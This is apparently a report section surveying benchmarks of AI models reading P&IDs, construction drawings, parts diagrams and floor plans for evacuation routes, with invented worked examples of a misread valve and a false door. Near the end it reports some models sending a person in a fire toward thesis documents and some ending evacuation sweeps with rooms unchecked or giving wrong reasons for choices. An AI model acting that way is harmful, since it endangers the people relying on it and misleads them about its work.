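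*Real5-OmniDocBench* scores reading order separately. On flat scans, PP-StructureV3 had an error of 0.092 for reading order and 0.094 for text, where 0 is perfect. Its overall score of 84.68 is almost exactly the average of its text, formula and table scores, so reading order apparently doesn't count towards it. A system could therefore read every word correctly but join the columns wrongly, and lose little or nothing in its overall score.

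Handwriting makes errors more likely and harder to notice. When Sun and colleagues changed only the font in their images, accuracy shifted by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Real handwriting varies more than that computer font, whose letters are regular. Nguyen and Zang's comparison suggests that when a multimodal model misreads handwriting, it often produces another real word. Handwritten notes on an old drawing may be the only record of changes made after it was printed.

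## Engineering drawings and equipment layouts

Most of the information in an engineering drawing is in its lines and symbols, not its text. In a chemical plant, the main drawing of this kind is the piping and instrumentation diagram, or P&ID, which shows the pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. A P&ID has no scale, so two valves that sit side by side on the sheet may be on different floors. An equipment layout shows where each machine stands but usually leaves out most of the piping. To use a P&ID, a reader has to recover five kinds of information:

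- symbols, which show what kind of item something is (a dot in the middle often turns a gate valve into a globe valve)
- tags, such as V-21, which identify the individual item
- connectivity, or which items the pipes and signal lines join
- flow direction, which determines whether a valve is upstream or downstream of a pump
- references to other sheets, for pipes that continue on another drawing

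OCR can recover the tags and sheet numbers on an engineering drawing. The rest of the information is in the graphics, so a model can read every word and still get the connections wrong.

### One wrong turn, one wrong valve

In a hypothetical plant, tank T-1 holds hot caustic soda and feeds pump P-1 through valve V-21. Tank T-2 holds cooling water and feeds pump P-2 through valve V-22. On the drawing, the two pipes cross between the valves and the pumps without joining.

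P-1 has a leaking seal. A worker has already closed the valve on the pump's outlet and asks a model which valve shuts off the supply. The model traces the pipe back from P-1, follows the wrong line at the crossing and replies, "Close V-22, on the line from T-2." The worker closes V-22, which cuts off the water to P-2, and then opens P-1, which is still connected to the caustic soda.

| What the model had to read | On the drawing | The model's reading |
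|---|---|---|
| Symbols | two tanks, two valves, two pumps | the same |
| Tags | T-1, T-2, V-21, V-22, P-1, P-2 | the same |
| Flow direction | from the tanks to the pumps | the same |
| Where P-1's pipe leads beyond the crossing | to V-21 | to V-22 |
| Valve to close | V-21 | V-22 |

The only misreading is in the fourth row, and the last row follows logically from it. If the model listed everything on the drawing, it would get all six tags right but only two of the four connections, because it would join V-22 to P-1 and V-21 to P-2. The worker would also see nothing wrong at the valve, because V-22 exists, carries the right label and closes normally.

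A misread digit could also have produced the answer "V-22", but a model that had only misread a digit would have placed the valve on the line from T-1. The reply names a different tank, which suggests that the model went wrong at the crossing. Crossings are a likely place for such an error, since they caused the largest drops in accuracy in the line-following tests. A shorter reply, "Close V-22", would have fit both explanations.

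### Tags and connections in process graphs

Many older plants have their P&IDs only on paper or as scans, so software cannot simply convert a CAD file. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to turn P&IDs into graphs, which list the items and their connections in a form other software can use. They measured tags and connections separately.

The researchers used only two drawings. One showed a nitrogen plant with 38 items and 53 connections. The other had 73 items and 101 connections, and they call it a flue gas plant in one part of the paper and a "slime and off-gas" plant in another. They cut each drawing into eight pieces and ran every method ten times.

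In the simplest method, the model had to produce the whole graph in one step. In the two-stage alternative, the model first listed the tags, and then a second copy of the model, which never received the drawing, worked out the connections from them. In the full version, the second copy also received a short description of the process and a document on how engineers usually name and connect equipment.

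| Method | Tags right, nitrogen plant / larger plant | Connections right, nitrogen plant / larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 86.3% / 78.4% | 55.6% / 58.9% |
| One step, with process description | 87.4% / 78.2% | 60.0% / 66.6% |
| Two stages, without design rules | 100% / 100% | 50.2% / 37.8% |
| Two stages, with description and design rules | 100% / 99.7% | 80.6% / 74.1% |

The best method missed about 10 connections on the smaller drawing and 26 on the larger one. If errors were independent, all five connections in a job that depends on five would be right only about a third of the time ($0.806^5 \approx 0.34$).

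These percentages also leave out connections that the model invented. Zhu and colleagues separately counted every difference between the model's graph and the true one, and the best method averaged 24 differences on the nitrogen plant. About 10 of these were missing connections. The model found all the tags, so the other 14 or so must be extra connections or connections of the wrong type.

The second stage inferred the connections from how plants are normally built, so the 80.6% also doesn't really measure reading. This inference works for a plant that follows the conventions, and both drawings used consistent tags. But if a contractor had swapped two pipes and updated the drawing, the tags would be the same and the method could not detect the change. In the invented plant, it might well join V-21 to P-1 based on their numbers, regardless of how the pipes ran.

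The design rules are a more likely cause of the improvement than splitting the task. Without the rules, the two-stage method got fewer connections right than the one-step method on both drawings. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, also found that asking GPT-5.6 for the items first and the connections second lowered its score for connections from 81.1 to 77.1, even though it had the image both times. Zhu and colleagues didn't try adding the rules to the one-step method, which would have tested this explanation.

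Guo and colleagues used a much larger test set of 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, including circuits, computer networks, food webs and route maps. They also tested the models on a smaller set of real diagrams. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Model | Items | Connections, all generated diagrams | Connections, generated circuits | Connections, real network diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
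| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |

Claude was slightly better than GPT-5.6 at finding the items but much worse at connecting them, so a test that scored only tags would wrongly rank Claude first. GPT-5.6's score for connections fell from 94.4 on simple diagrams to 76.8 on difficult ones, which tend to have more items and more intersecting lines. Arrows added little difficulty, since GPT-5.6 scored the same on route maps whether the connections ran one way or both ways.

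Training helped a great deal on diagrams of the same kind. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 18,000 of the generated diagrams scored 91.6 for connections, ahead of GPT-5.6. On the real network diagrams it scored only 53.2, up from 49.8 before training. A high score from a specially trained system is therefore weak evidence of how well it will read drawings in another style.

### Whole sheets

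The results so far concern extracting a complete graph. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 377 practical questions about 107 complete sheets from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. An answer counted as right only if it contained every essential element. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 52.7%, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 47.3% and Qwen3.8-Max at 46.8%.

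The researchers sorted a sample of the errors by where the answer first went wrong:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong relation between items, such as a connection, path or direction | 47.3% |
| Mistake in combining the evidence or calculating | 23.4% |
| Correct detail attached to the wrong item | 17.2% |
| Misread text, number or symbol | 12.1% |

The invented valve error belongs in the first row. The shares partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers looked for ones that required several pieces of evidence. Simple lookup questions would probably produce a larger share of misread text.

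Some of the wrong relations may also have come from details too small to make out. When the researchers gave four models the full sheet plus four overlapping crops, average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3%. But another method, in which the model chose up to two regions and reread them, lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44.1% to 36.5%, perhaps because the model chose the wrong regions or missed a view outside them.

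### Counting doors and windows

Models have trouble counting symbols, even though the task requires no line-following. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten models on counting the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans, and scored the counts by exact match.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
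| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

The other seven models were Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V, Nemotron Nano 12B V2 VL, Nova 2 Lite and Command A Vision. They got 9% to 12% of the door counts right and 3% to 18% of the window counts.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on doors and windows was often 40% to 55%, but no model reached 40% on either. That range fits the best models' average across all categories. The paper lists Gemini's average as 51%, though its four published scores average 61%. The prompt also asked for a count of all enclosed spaces, so a fifth, unpublished score may have lowered the average.

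Many of the wrong counts were fairly close. Gemini's door counts were off by 15% on average, which would be three doors on a plan with 20. That might be accurate enough for a rough cost estimate, but not for an order or an inspection list.

Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that models do better on bedrooms and toilets because plans often label them in words, while doors and windows appear only as symbols. The smaller number of bedrooms probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose a typical plan has three bedrooms and 12 doors. A model that handles each item correctly 97% of the time would get the bedrooms right on 91% of plans and the doors right on 69%. GPT-5.2 did get the bedrooms right on 91% of plans, but it got the doors right on only 28%.

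The counting rules may account for some of the errors. Under these rules, a double door counted as two doors, a French door as a window, and several windows with no gap between them as one. A model could recognise every symbol and still get the total wrong by misapplying a rule.

The same study included 192 questions about 21 drawings, and the models again did better on questions about text. The best models answered up to 95% of the text questions correctly, but scored between 60% and the high 70s on spatial questions, such as which rooms are next to each other. Counting was the weakest category.

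Newer models count much better on ordinary images. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) reports November counting scores of 90.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 86.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 86.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. Roboflow has a commercial interest because it sells computer vision tools. More importantly, its test uses general images, whose objects are usually easier to recognise than an arc that stands for a door.

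*Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026), from the same month, is a closer comparison. Its 1,574 questions cover floor plans, circuits, mechanical drawings and molecules.

| Model | Doors | Symbols on CAD floor plans | Mechanical drawings | Molecules | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 17% | 67.8% | 89.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 26% | 43.5% | 86.1% | 54.1% |
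| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 25% | 44.7% | 91.2% | 51.9% |

The best door score is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in January, but here the models had to count particular kinds of door, such as bedroom doors, so they had to work out which room each door belonged to. The door scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions, too few to rank the three models. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for Gemini and Claude and set it to medium for GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the best current results may be higher.

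Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 51.8% of the time when there were six to ten items and 61.8% of the time when there were more than ten, so the number of items is not the main difficulty. Scores were highest for molecules, even though chemists leave most carbon atoms unlabelled. A model may recognise a familiar molecule and recall its formula, but it can't recall how many doors an unfamiliar house has.

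### Right totals with the wrong symbols

If a model misses one valve and counts a similar symbol as a valve, the two mistakes cancel out and the total is still right. This may not matter to someone buying valves in bulk, but a worker who relies on the model's list to close every valve would leave one open.

For 722 of their questions, Li, Yang and Xu knew the true position of every item and compared it with the boxes the models drew. The average overlap was 42.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 29.0% for Claude Opus 5. A loosely drawn box lowers this score even when it surrounds the right symbol, so the figures overstate how often the models counted the wrong things. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overlap but Gemini had the most accurate totals, which is another sign that locating items and counting them are different abilities.

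*BlueprintSymVL* (Shteriyanov, Dzhusupova and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by requiring models to get both the count and the labels of the symbols right. It also gave them a picture of the symbol to look for, because companies often use their own symbols, which a model may not have learned in training. The paper tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and two open ones, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and InternVL 2.5 78B. The models did worse on cluttered drawings, confused similar symbols and sometimes reported symbols that were not there. All four models are now old, but newer ones still have to read cluttered drawings and tell similar symbols apart.

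### Beams, welds and grid lines

Construction drawings mark positions with lettered and numbered grid lines, so finding a beam is partly like finding a cell in a table. *DrawingVQA* (Jung, Fu and Golparvar-Fard, 2026) contains 92 questions about 33 structural drawings from private projects. Most are multiple choice, with wrong options based on mistakes that people make on the job. The drawings had never been public, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

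| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Professionals with at least three years' experience | 94.9% |
| Graduate students and new professionals | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% |
| Undergraduates | 62.8% |
| o3 | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.2% |

The professionals' overall score is higher than their scores on all three levels of difficulty (90.0%, 85.0% and 93.3%), so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Weighting the three scores by the number of questions gives about 89%, which would still put the professionals well ahead of every model, even though they had only a minute per question and could not look anything up.

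Gemini 3 Pro's scores also varied widely between tasks. It scored 93.8% on administrative questions, such as the date of a drawing, but 33.3% on working out quantities. The second score appears to be based on only 12 questions, so it is imprecise.

The errors included misread beam labels, mistakes in tables of columns and wrong length calculations. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B had to identify the steel beam at grid position P.8. The beam was a W21x50, but the model chose a W24, which is a different size. Attention maps showed that the model's attention had drifted to other grid labels. This is consistent with the model looking in the wrong place, although attention maps are only a rough guide to what a model used.

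Giving models the text and lines in machine-readable form did not reliably fix this. When Jung and colleagues replaced images of full sheets with the original PDF files, GPT-4o and o3 each gained 5.4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.2. Although the file contained both the letter and the lines, models often still did not work out how they fit together on the sheet and couldn't count the columns along grid line Q.

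In another test, Jung and colleagues removed a small circle from the welding symbol on a drawing of a slab anchor. The circle means the welder should weld all the way round the joint, as builders normally do with slab anchors. Models still chose the all-round weld when the circle was missing. This is one example, but it shows models relying on the language prior when they read a real engineering detail. A model that fills in missing symbols this way would be useless for checking whether a drawing has left any out.

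### Parts diagrams in repair manuals

Repair manuals often show a machine taken apart, with a numbered leader line pointing to each part. A separate table lists each part's name, part number and quantity. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-VL-32B on diagrams from US military manuals for vehicles, aircraft engines and a barge crane.

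The first task was to list every numbered part on 494 diagrams. The models listed 61% to 87% of the numbers, depending on the model and the prompt. A model gets credit for writing "14" even if it describes the wrong component, although the researchers treat the score as a measure of success in identifying parts. The score also doesn't penalise extra numbers, so on a diagram with parts numbered 1 to 23, a model could score 100% by listing every number from 1 to 30.

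The descriptions matched the manual's wording poorly, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 out of 1. This result is less bad than it looks, because the models received the diagram without the parts table and had to name each part from its appearance. They also lost points for writing "self-locking nut" where the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE".

The types of error are more useful than the scores:

- Some answers stopped after 10 to 15 parts when the diagram had more than 30.
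- Models attached the right description to the wrong number, mostly where leader lines were dense and overlapped.
- When they couldn't read a quantity, models often wrote "1" instead of leaving it out.

The second error resembles the valve error because the model again has to follow a line, in this case a leader line. The third is a silent error that could leave a mechanic with one seal for a job that needs four.

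Wiring diagrams were the hardest type. Models found an average of 62% of the items in them, compared with 79% in ordinary parts diagrams. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of simple part numbers. A model has to interpret connector codes and labels on bundles of wires instead.

In the second task, the models received both the diagram and the parts table and answered 60 questions that an expert had written about 12 diagrams. Other models graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct, and the averages ranged from 2.6 to 3.2. With so few questions, the differences between models mean little. The graders also agreed only moderately with an expert who checked 15 answers.

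In an earlier study with a similar aim, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Technical Drawing Analysis*, Banotra, Dzhusupova and colleagues (2025) asked five models to match 60 drawings of individual pipe runs to their lists of materials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 70%, while open models had trouble with complex layouts.

### Pipes that continue on another sheet

A large plant needs many P&IDs, and a pipe that reaches the edge of one sheet usually ends in an arrow marked with the number of the next sheet. Kondratenko and colleagues note that their test uses one drawing at a time and does not cover these links between sheets. *LED-BENCH* also provides a single sheet per question, so a good score on either test is weak evidence that a model can trace a pipe through a set of drawings.

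Suppose the pipe between V-21 and P-1 has a branch that ends in an arrow to sheet 14. On sheet 14, the branch leads to a second tank of caustic soda through valve V-35. To isolate the pump, the worker has to close both V-21 and V-35. If a model follows the correct line at the crossing and answers only "V-21", a worker who closes just that valve leaves the pump open to the second tank. If the worker has uploaded only the first sheet, the best a model can do is name V-21, point out the branch and ask for sheet 14.

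## Floor plans and evacuation routes

To find a way out of a building from its plan, a reader has to know which spaces a person can walk between. It helps to treat the plan as a graph in which each room, corridor or staircase is a node. An edge joins two nodes only if there is a passable opening between them, such as a door; a shared wall is not enough. A process drawing can also be treated as a graph, but its edges are pipes, which are drawn as lines, while a door on a floor plan is mostly a gap in a line.

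### One false door, one missed door

Suppose someone in an office asks a model for the shortest way out. The table lists the openings on an invented floor plan, followed by two misreadings of the plan, each with one of the six rows wrong.

| Between | Walk | On the plan | With a false door | With a missed door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and corridor | 3 m | door | door | door |
| Corridor and storeroom | 8 m | door | door | door |
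| Storeroom and east stairs | 4 m | wall | **door** | wall |
| Corridor and kitchen | 10 m | door | door | door |
| Kitchen and east stairs | 6 m | door | door | **wall** |
| Corridor and west stairs | 35 m | door | door | door |
| Shortest way out | | 19 m, through the kitchen | 15 m, through the storeroom | 38 m, to the west stairs |

The false door sends the person 11 m into a storeroom with no other exit. If they return to the corridor and find the kitchen route at once, they walk 35 m in total instead of 19 m. In smoke they may not find it. The missed door sends them 38 m to the west stairs, twice as far as necessary, but that route does exist. A missed door is worse when it is the only exit, because the model must then either report that there is no way out or invent one.

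False doors also have a way of ending up on the recommended route. Let $a$ be the distance from the person to the near side of the false door, $w$ the supposed walk through it, and $b$ the distance from there to the exit. The shortest route in the misread graph is then

$$d_{\text{misread}} = \min(d_{\text{true}},\; a + w + b)$$

When a model is asked for the nearest exit, the shortest route will run through a false door that seems to offer a shortcut. Other false doors are harmless because the route doesn't use them. If a plan has 15 walls between neighbouring spaces and a model has an independent 2% chance of reporting a false door in each, it will report at least one on 26% of such plans ($1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 0.26$).

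### Routes through walls

*Blueprint-Bench* (2025), a test in which models produce floor plans, originally used language models to read the finished plans for scoring. The developers switched to another method because the models repeatedly treated adjacent rooms as connected when the rooms shared no door. The models also tended to name the living room as the largest room when it wasn't, apparently because of the language prior. *LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation* (2026) describes a system for blind users whose prompt specifies that two rooms are adjacent only if they share a door or passage. On street maps, OpenAI's o3 made a similar mistake in *CartoMapQA* (2025), where its most common routing error, at 26%, was joining roads that don't meet.

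*SVG Decomposition for Enhancing Large Multimodal Models Visualization Comprehension* (Lee and Sarvghad, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. It tested three models, now old, on 75 plans of single-storey homes, 33 of low and 42 of moderate complexity, from a collection that includes the true graph of each home. The models had to count the rooms, name them, and give a route from one room to another. They received each plan as an ordinary image, as vector code (SVG), or as both. Vector code is text that lists the coordinates of every wall and label, so nothing in it is blurred or too small to read. A route counted as valid only if every step followed an edge of the true graph.

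| Plans and input | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, image | 74.1% | 61.2% | 25.9% |
| Low complexity, vector code | 63.9% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Low complexity, both | 69.4% | 65.3% | 5.4% |
| Moderate complexity, image | 62.1% | 54.7% | 23.2% |
| Moderate complexity, vector code | 61.1% | 71.6% | 13.7% |
| Moderate complexity, both | 68.4% | 72.6% | 1.1% |

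Given only the image, GPT-4o named the rooms almost perfectly (F1 of 0.96 to 0.97), but between a quarter and two fifths of its routes were impossible. Models similarly found the tags on process drawings more reliably than the connections.

Lee and Sarvghad conclude that vector code often hinders route-finding. It lowered the score in eight of the twelve comparisons with the plain image, including all four for Llama. But Claude's score rose by about 17 points on the moderately complex plans, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The paper gives the number of routes as 384 for the simpler plans and 598 for the others, but the percentages in the table all match whole numbers of routes out of 147 and 95, respectively. With 95 routes, the margin of error around a score of 60% is about 10 points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

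Nearly all the invalid routes analysed passed through walls or joined rooms that weren't connected. In one Finnish flat, routes from models went straight from the dining area to the balcony, although the plan shows no door between them. The rest, 7.9% of Llama's invalid routes from vector code, left out a room, such as the kitchen between the hall and the dining area. These routes also use an edge that isn't in the graph, but a person following one might just walk through the kitchen.

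Detours were much rarer. With images of the simpler plans, 74.1% of GPT-4o's routes were valid and 72.8% were also the shortest possible, so only about 1 route in 75 was valid but longer than necessary. This suggests that false doors were a bigger problem than missed ones. However, many small homes have only one way between two rooms, so missing a door there can't produce a detour. Missed doors could cause more detours on an office floor with several staircases.

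### When someone has already marked the doors

*Vision Language Models Can Parse Floor Plan Maps* (DeFazio, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion with some of the same technology. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet plans with 9 to 11 rooms and asked for a sequence of actions that would take a robot from one room to another. On one plan, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time on tasks that took nine actions.

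Those nine actions cover three doors, because the robot has to approach, open and go through each one. If errors were independent, a 96% success rate would mean choosing the right door 98.6% of the time. The researchers had also done much of the work of reading the plan beforehand. They removed furniture and other markings by hand, drew each door as a yellow rectangle with its own number, and repeated the room names near doors and junctions. In the prompt, they told the model that no other doors existed and instructed it to list what each door connected before planning.

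Accuracy fell when the researchers joined two copies of a plan into a larger one, and significantly so when they labelled each room only once. So the two studies probably don't conflict. GPT-4o planned routes fairly well when the doors were marked, but made many more mistakes when it had to find them on an unedited plan. The plans also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the markings.

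DeFazio and colleagues also had a four-legged robot photograph a floor plan in a campus building. After a person edited the photograph, GPT-4o or a similar model could plan a route from a laboratory to a classroom, and the robot walked it. This shows that the approach can work in a real building, but it was only one demonstration.

### Openings that are too narrow

Whether an opening is passable also depends on who is using it. A staircase is a route for most people but not for someone in a wheelchair, and a cluttered passage may be too narrow for some people. Two recent benchmarks test models on this with views of rooms instead of floor plans.

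*CapNav* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on video tours of 45 indoor spaces, asking whether and how various people and robots could get from one place to another. Of 1,500 answers the researchers inspected, 659 linked places that weren't next to each other or started or ended in the wrong place. Another 418 reported nonexistent obstacles, such as closed doors. These are the video equivalents of false and missed doors, and the first kind was again more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 86.0 on routes for an adult without a disability and 65.5 on those for a wheelchair user. All the models had more trouble with narrow passages and tight turning spaces than with stairs, which are easier to recognise.

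GPT-6 Astra has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Zero-Shot Egocentric Waypoint Decision-Making in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) introduces EgoPathBench, in which a model sees one picture of a room with numbered points and lists the points along a route. Astra succeeded on 41.7% of the questions when the traveller had no width and on 10.0% when it was a robot 0.6 m wide. People also found the robot version hard, and on a sample of only ten questions they and Astra both succeeded on 30%.

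The researchers then asked Astra whether individual steps in 50 of its own routes were possible. It accepted 308 of the 318 possible steps but rejected only 21 of the 59 blocked ones. A model with this bias will often report a way through that doesn't exist.

### Turning left and right the wrong way round

Even when the route is correct, left and right depend on which way the person is facing. If all directions are angles measured clockwise from the top of the plan, then

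$$\text{turn} = \text{direction of the exit} - \text{direction the person faces}$$

Suppose the exit is towards the right edge of the plan, at 90°. Someone facing the top of the plan (0°) has to turn 90° clockwise, to the right, but someone facing the bottom (180°) has to turn $90° - 180° = -90°$, to the left. A model that wrongly assumes the second person is facing the top sends them right, away from the exit.

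A well-placed evacuation plan removes most of this difficulty, because whatever is straight ahead of the reader is at the top. The fire-code text in the City of Columbus' *Example Incorrect Orientation Emergency Evacuation Plan* requires schools to post plans with "proper occupant-to-building orientation", and the accompanying sample shows an incorrectly oriented plan. A caretaker can easily make this mistake by hanging the same print on the opposite wall of a corridor, where the reader faces the other way and left and right swap. *Factors Affecting Emergency Evacuation* describes an experiment with people in which researchers deliberately hung two nearly identical plans on opposite walls at the starting point, only one of which matched the layout of the site.

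A model can't determine from a close-up photograph whether a plan is hung correctly, or whether the hotel guest will still be facing the wall when the answer arrives. A guest who has turned round to look down the corridor will follow a correct "turn left" in the wrong direction.

Models also make errors when they convert between a map and a person's view. *m2sv* (2026) tested whether models could match a photograph of a street to a direction on an overhead map. They often identified the landmarks correctly but swapped left and right, particularly at four-way junctions. In an example from *SpatialBench* (2025), a model recognised the vehicles in a scene but mistook the camera's forward direction for the robot's, so it chose "turn left" instead of "turn right".

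Models also have difficulty finding their own position on a map. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost on Campus*, asked eight models to locate themselves or a goal on an overhead map of a university campus. The models averaged 39.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-27B tried to navigate the campus 150 times under each of several conditions. With the goal marked on a map, it got within 2.5 m of the goal in only two more runs than with no map. When the map also showed the model's current position and the direction it was facing, the gain was 17 runs.

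A "you are here" dot shows the guest's position, and a correctly hung plan implies which way the guest is facing. But the dot marks only where the guest started, while the map in this experiment kept showing the model where it was as it moved.

### Posted evacuation plans

Very little of this evidence concerns the plans posted on walls. Lee and Sarvghad used plans of homes, and DeFazio and colleagues used architectural plans, apart from one photograph in their demonstration. *CapNav* and EgoPathBench contain no plans, and the maps in *Lost on Campus* show outdoor areas from above.

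Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Evacuation Map Guided Navigation via Topological Alignment and VLM Reasoning*, use evacuation maps to guide a robot to a chosen room. They note that such maps often distort a building's shape and give no distances, so their system extracts the connections between rooms and matches them with a second map that the robot builds as it moves. A language model only suggests intermediate goals. The system did much better than the alternatives they tested. However, its success rate is little evidence of how reliable a chatbot's answers would be, because a person with a phone has no second map to correct the first.

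None of these studies measures how often a model would send the hotel guest to the wrong exit. Posted plans may be easier to read than the home plans because they usually mark the exits, the routes and the reader's position, so a model could follow a green arrow without identifying any doors. They may also be harder, since the symbols can cover openings and a photograph taken through a glass frame may have reflections. Until someone tests current models on photographs of posted plans, the error rates for home plans are only a rough guide.

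Research on human readers goes back further. Klippel, Freksa and Winter (2006) assessed three existing maps against design criteria in *You-Are-Here Maps in Emergencies: The Danger of Getting Lost*. A model that reads a badly designed map accurately will repeat the map's faults in its answer.

### Choosing documents over the exit

A model can also make a bad choice when it has no floor plan to misread. In *Before We Trust Them*, first titled *Safety Not Found (404)*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) described a building fire to five models and asked which of four directions to take. In the hard version, the person adds that important thesis materials are in the building. Each model answered the same prompt 100 times.

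| Model | Chose the exit, hard version |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash directed the person to the professor's office, where the documents were, in 32 of the 100 trials. In one trial it chose a server room that appeared only in the list of possible answers.

The prompt for this task described in words what lay in each direction and included no image, so the result shows a bad decision rather than a visual misreading. The result also comes from a single prompt, and slightly different wording might have produced a very different score. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o refused to respond to such prompts, but the table lists its score as 98%. The models are also old. Still, the result shows that reading a plan perfectly would not guarantee safe advice, and that an older model can do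 better than its successor on a particular prompt.

The same paper tested route-finding on small maps made of typed characters. GPT-5 found a valid route in all 300 attempts on three fully specified maps. This fits the results for plans with marked doors, since a strong model could find the way once the layout was in a form it could read.

Two more maps contained squares marked as unknown, much like a door too blurred to make out. On one map there was a way round them, and GPT-5 assumed in every trial that they were impassable. On the other, the only route ran through an unknown square. The model could either say that no route existed or state an assumption and go through, and both answers counted as correct. GPT-5 was right 93% of the time but said there was no route in only 27% of the trials, so in about two thirds of them it must have assumed that the square was open. The researchers count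 this as success because the model had to state its assumption. For someone in a burning building, a route through a door that may not exist is useful only if they notice that assumption.

### When a room's name outweighs its contents

Names can mislead a model even after it has explored a building. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools, over 5,552 episodes. In each episode, an evacuation alarm has gone off. The model moves through unknown rooms to check that nobody is left inside, then picks the safest room for people to gather in. It has first-person pictures but no floor plan.

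To test the effect of names, the researchers swapped the name of the chosen room with that of another room and had the model repeat its final decision. The objects, the doors and the current picture stayed the same. For example, if a model had picked the office over the kitchen, the room with the stove would now be called the office. A model that relied on the contents should still choose the original room.

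Open-weight models moved to the room with the familiar name in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when the researchers repeated the question. Closed models did so in 22% of cases, compared with 5%. The effect was statistically significant in seven of the eleven models and strongest in Qwen3-VL 235B, at 39 percentage points.

The models also used the contents. When the researchers removed all the names, the open-weight models kept their original choice 65% of the time and the closed models 73%, not much less often than when the question was unchanged. Like other expectations, names do the most harm when they contradict the evidence, as when an old plan still labels a room "lobby" after it has been converted to another use.

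To save money, the researchers switched reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so their results may understate what these models can do. Gemini, the only one of the three with reasoning on, was also the only one of the eleven models that showed no effect from the swapped names. That hints that reasoning might help, but Gemini differs from the others in many other ways.

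Several models stopped searching too soon. When a program kept notes for them, Claude and GPT-6 Sol each ended 74% of their episodes with rooms unvisited and time to spare, a serious failing when the job is to check that nobody is left inside. They did this much less often when they had to keep track of everything themselves. Gemini entered 98% of the rooms, but about 40% of the checkable claims it gave as reasons for its choice were wrong, so a reader would have had trouble telling a well-founded choice from a poor one.

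### Fires that move

The shortest route on a plan is safe only if nothing dangerous lies along it. In *Guide Me Out*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had models direct simulated civilians, played by other copies of the models, past threats to the exits of small towns. Every civilian started with at least one safe route, so all of them could have escaped if neither the guide nor the civilians made mistakes.

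On the easiest maps, Gemma 3 led 15.7% of the civilians into a threat when the threats stayed put and 45.6% when they moved at random. GPT-5.4 did better than the open models, but on the hardest maps it saved only 65.6% of the civilians when it gave them detailed personal instructions and 54.6% when it sent a message to everyone. The followers may have caused some of these failures.

The researchers also replaced the guide's picture of the town with a written list of which points were connected. The list gave the models the correct graph, but the share of civilians Gemma saved was 26 percentage points lower than with the picture. The list left out the geometry, which probably made it harder to tell which way led away from danger. A good route requires a correct graph, but some models seem to use a picture of the layout better than a list.

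A system designed for the purpose can avoid much of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described one such system, Safe Step, in June 2026. According to NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, it receives the building's layout as data instead of reading photographs of plans, and it learns by trial and error in simulated fires. It isn't a language model. In use, it would take live readings from sensors in the building and control electronic exit signs.

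Safe Step also has a numerical goal. It looks for the route with the lowest total exposure to toxic gases, allowing for how the fire will develop while the person is walking. In simplified form, the exposure along a route is

$$E = \sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i$$

where $\Delta t_i$ is the time spent on each stretch and $r_i$ is the exposure per second there when the person arrives.

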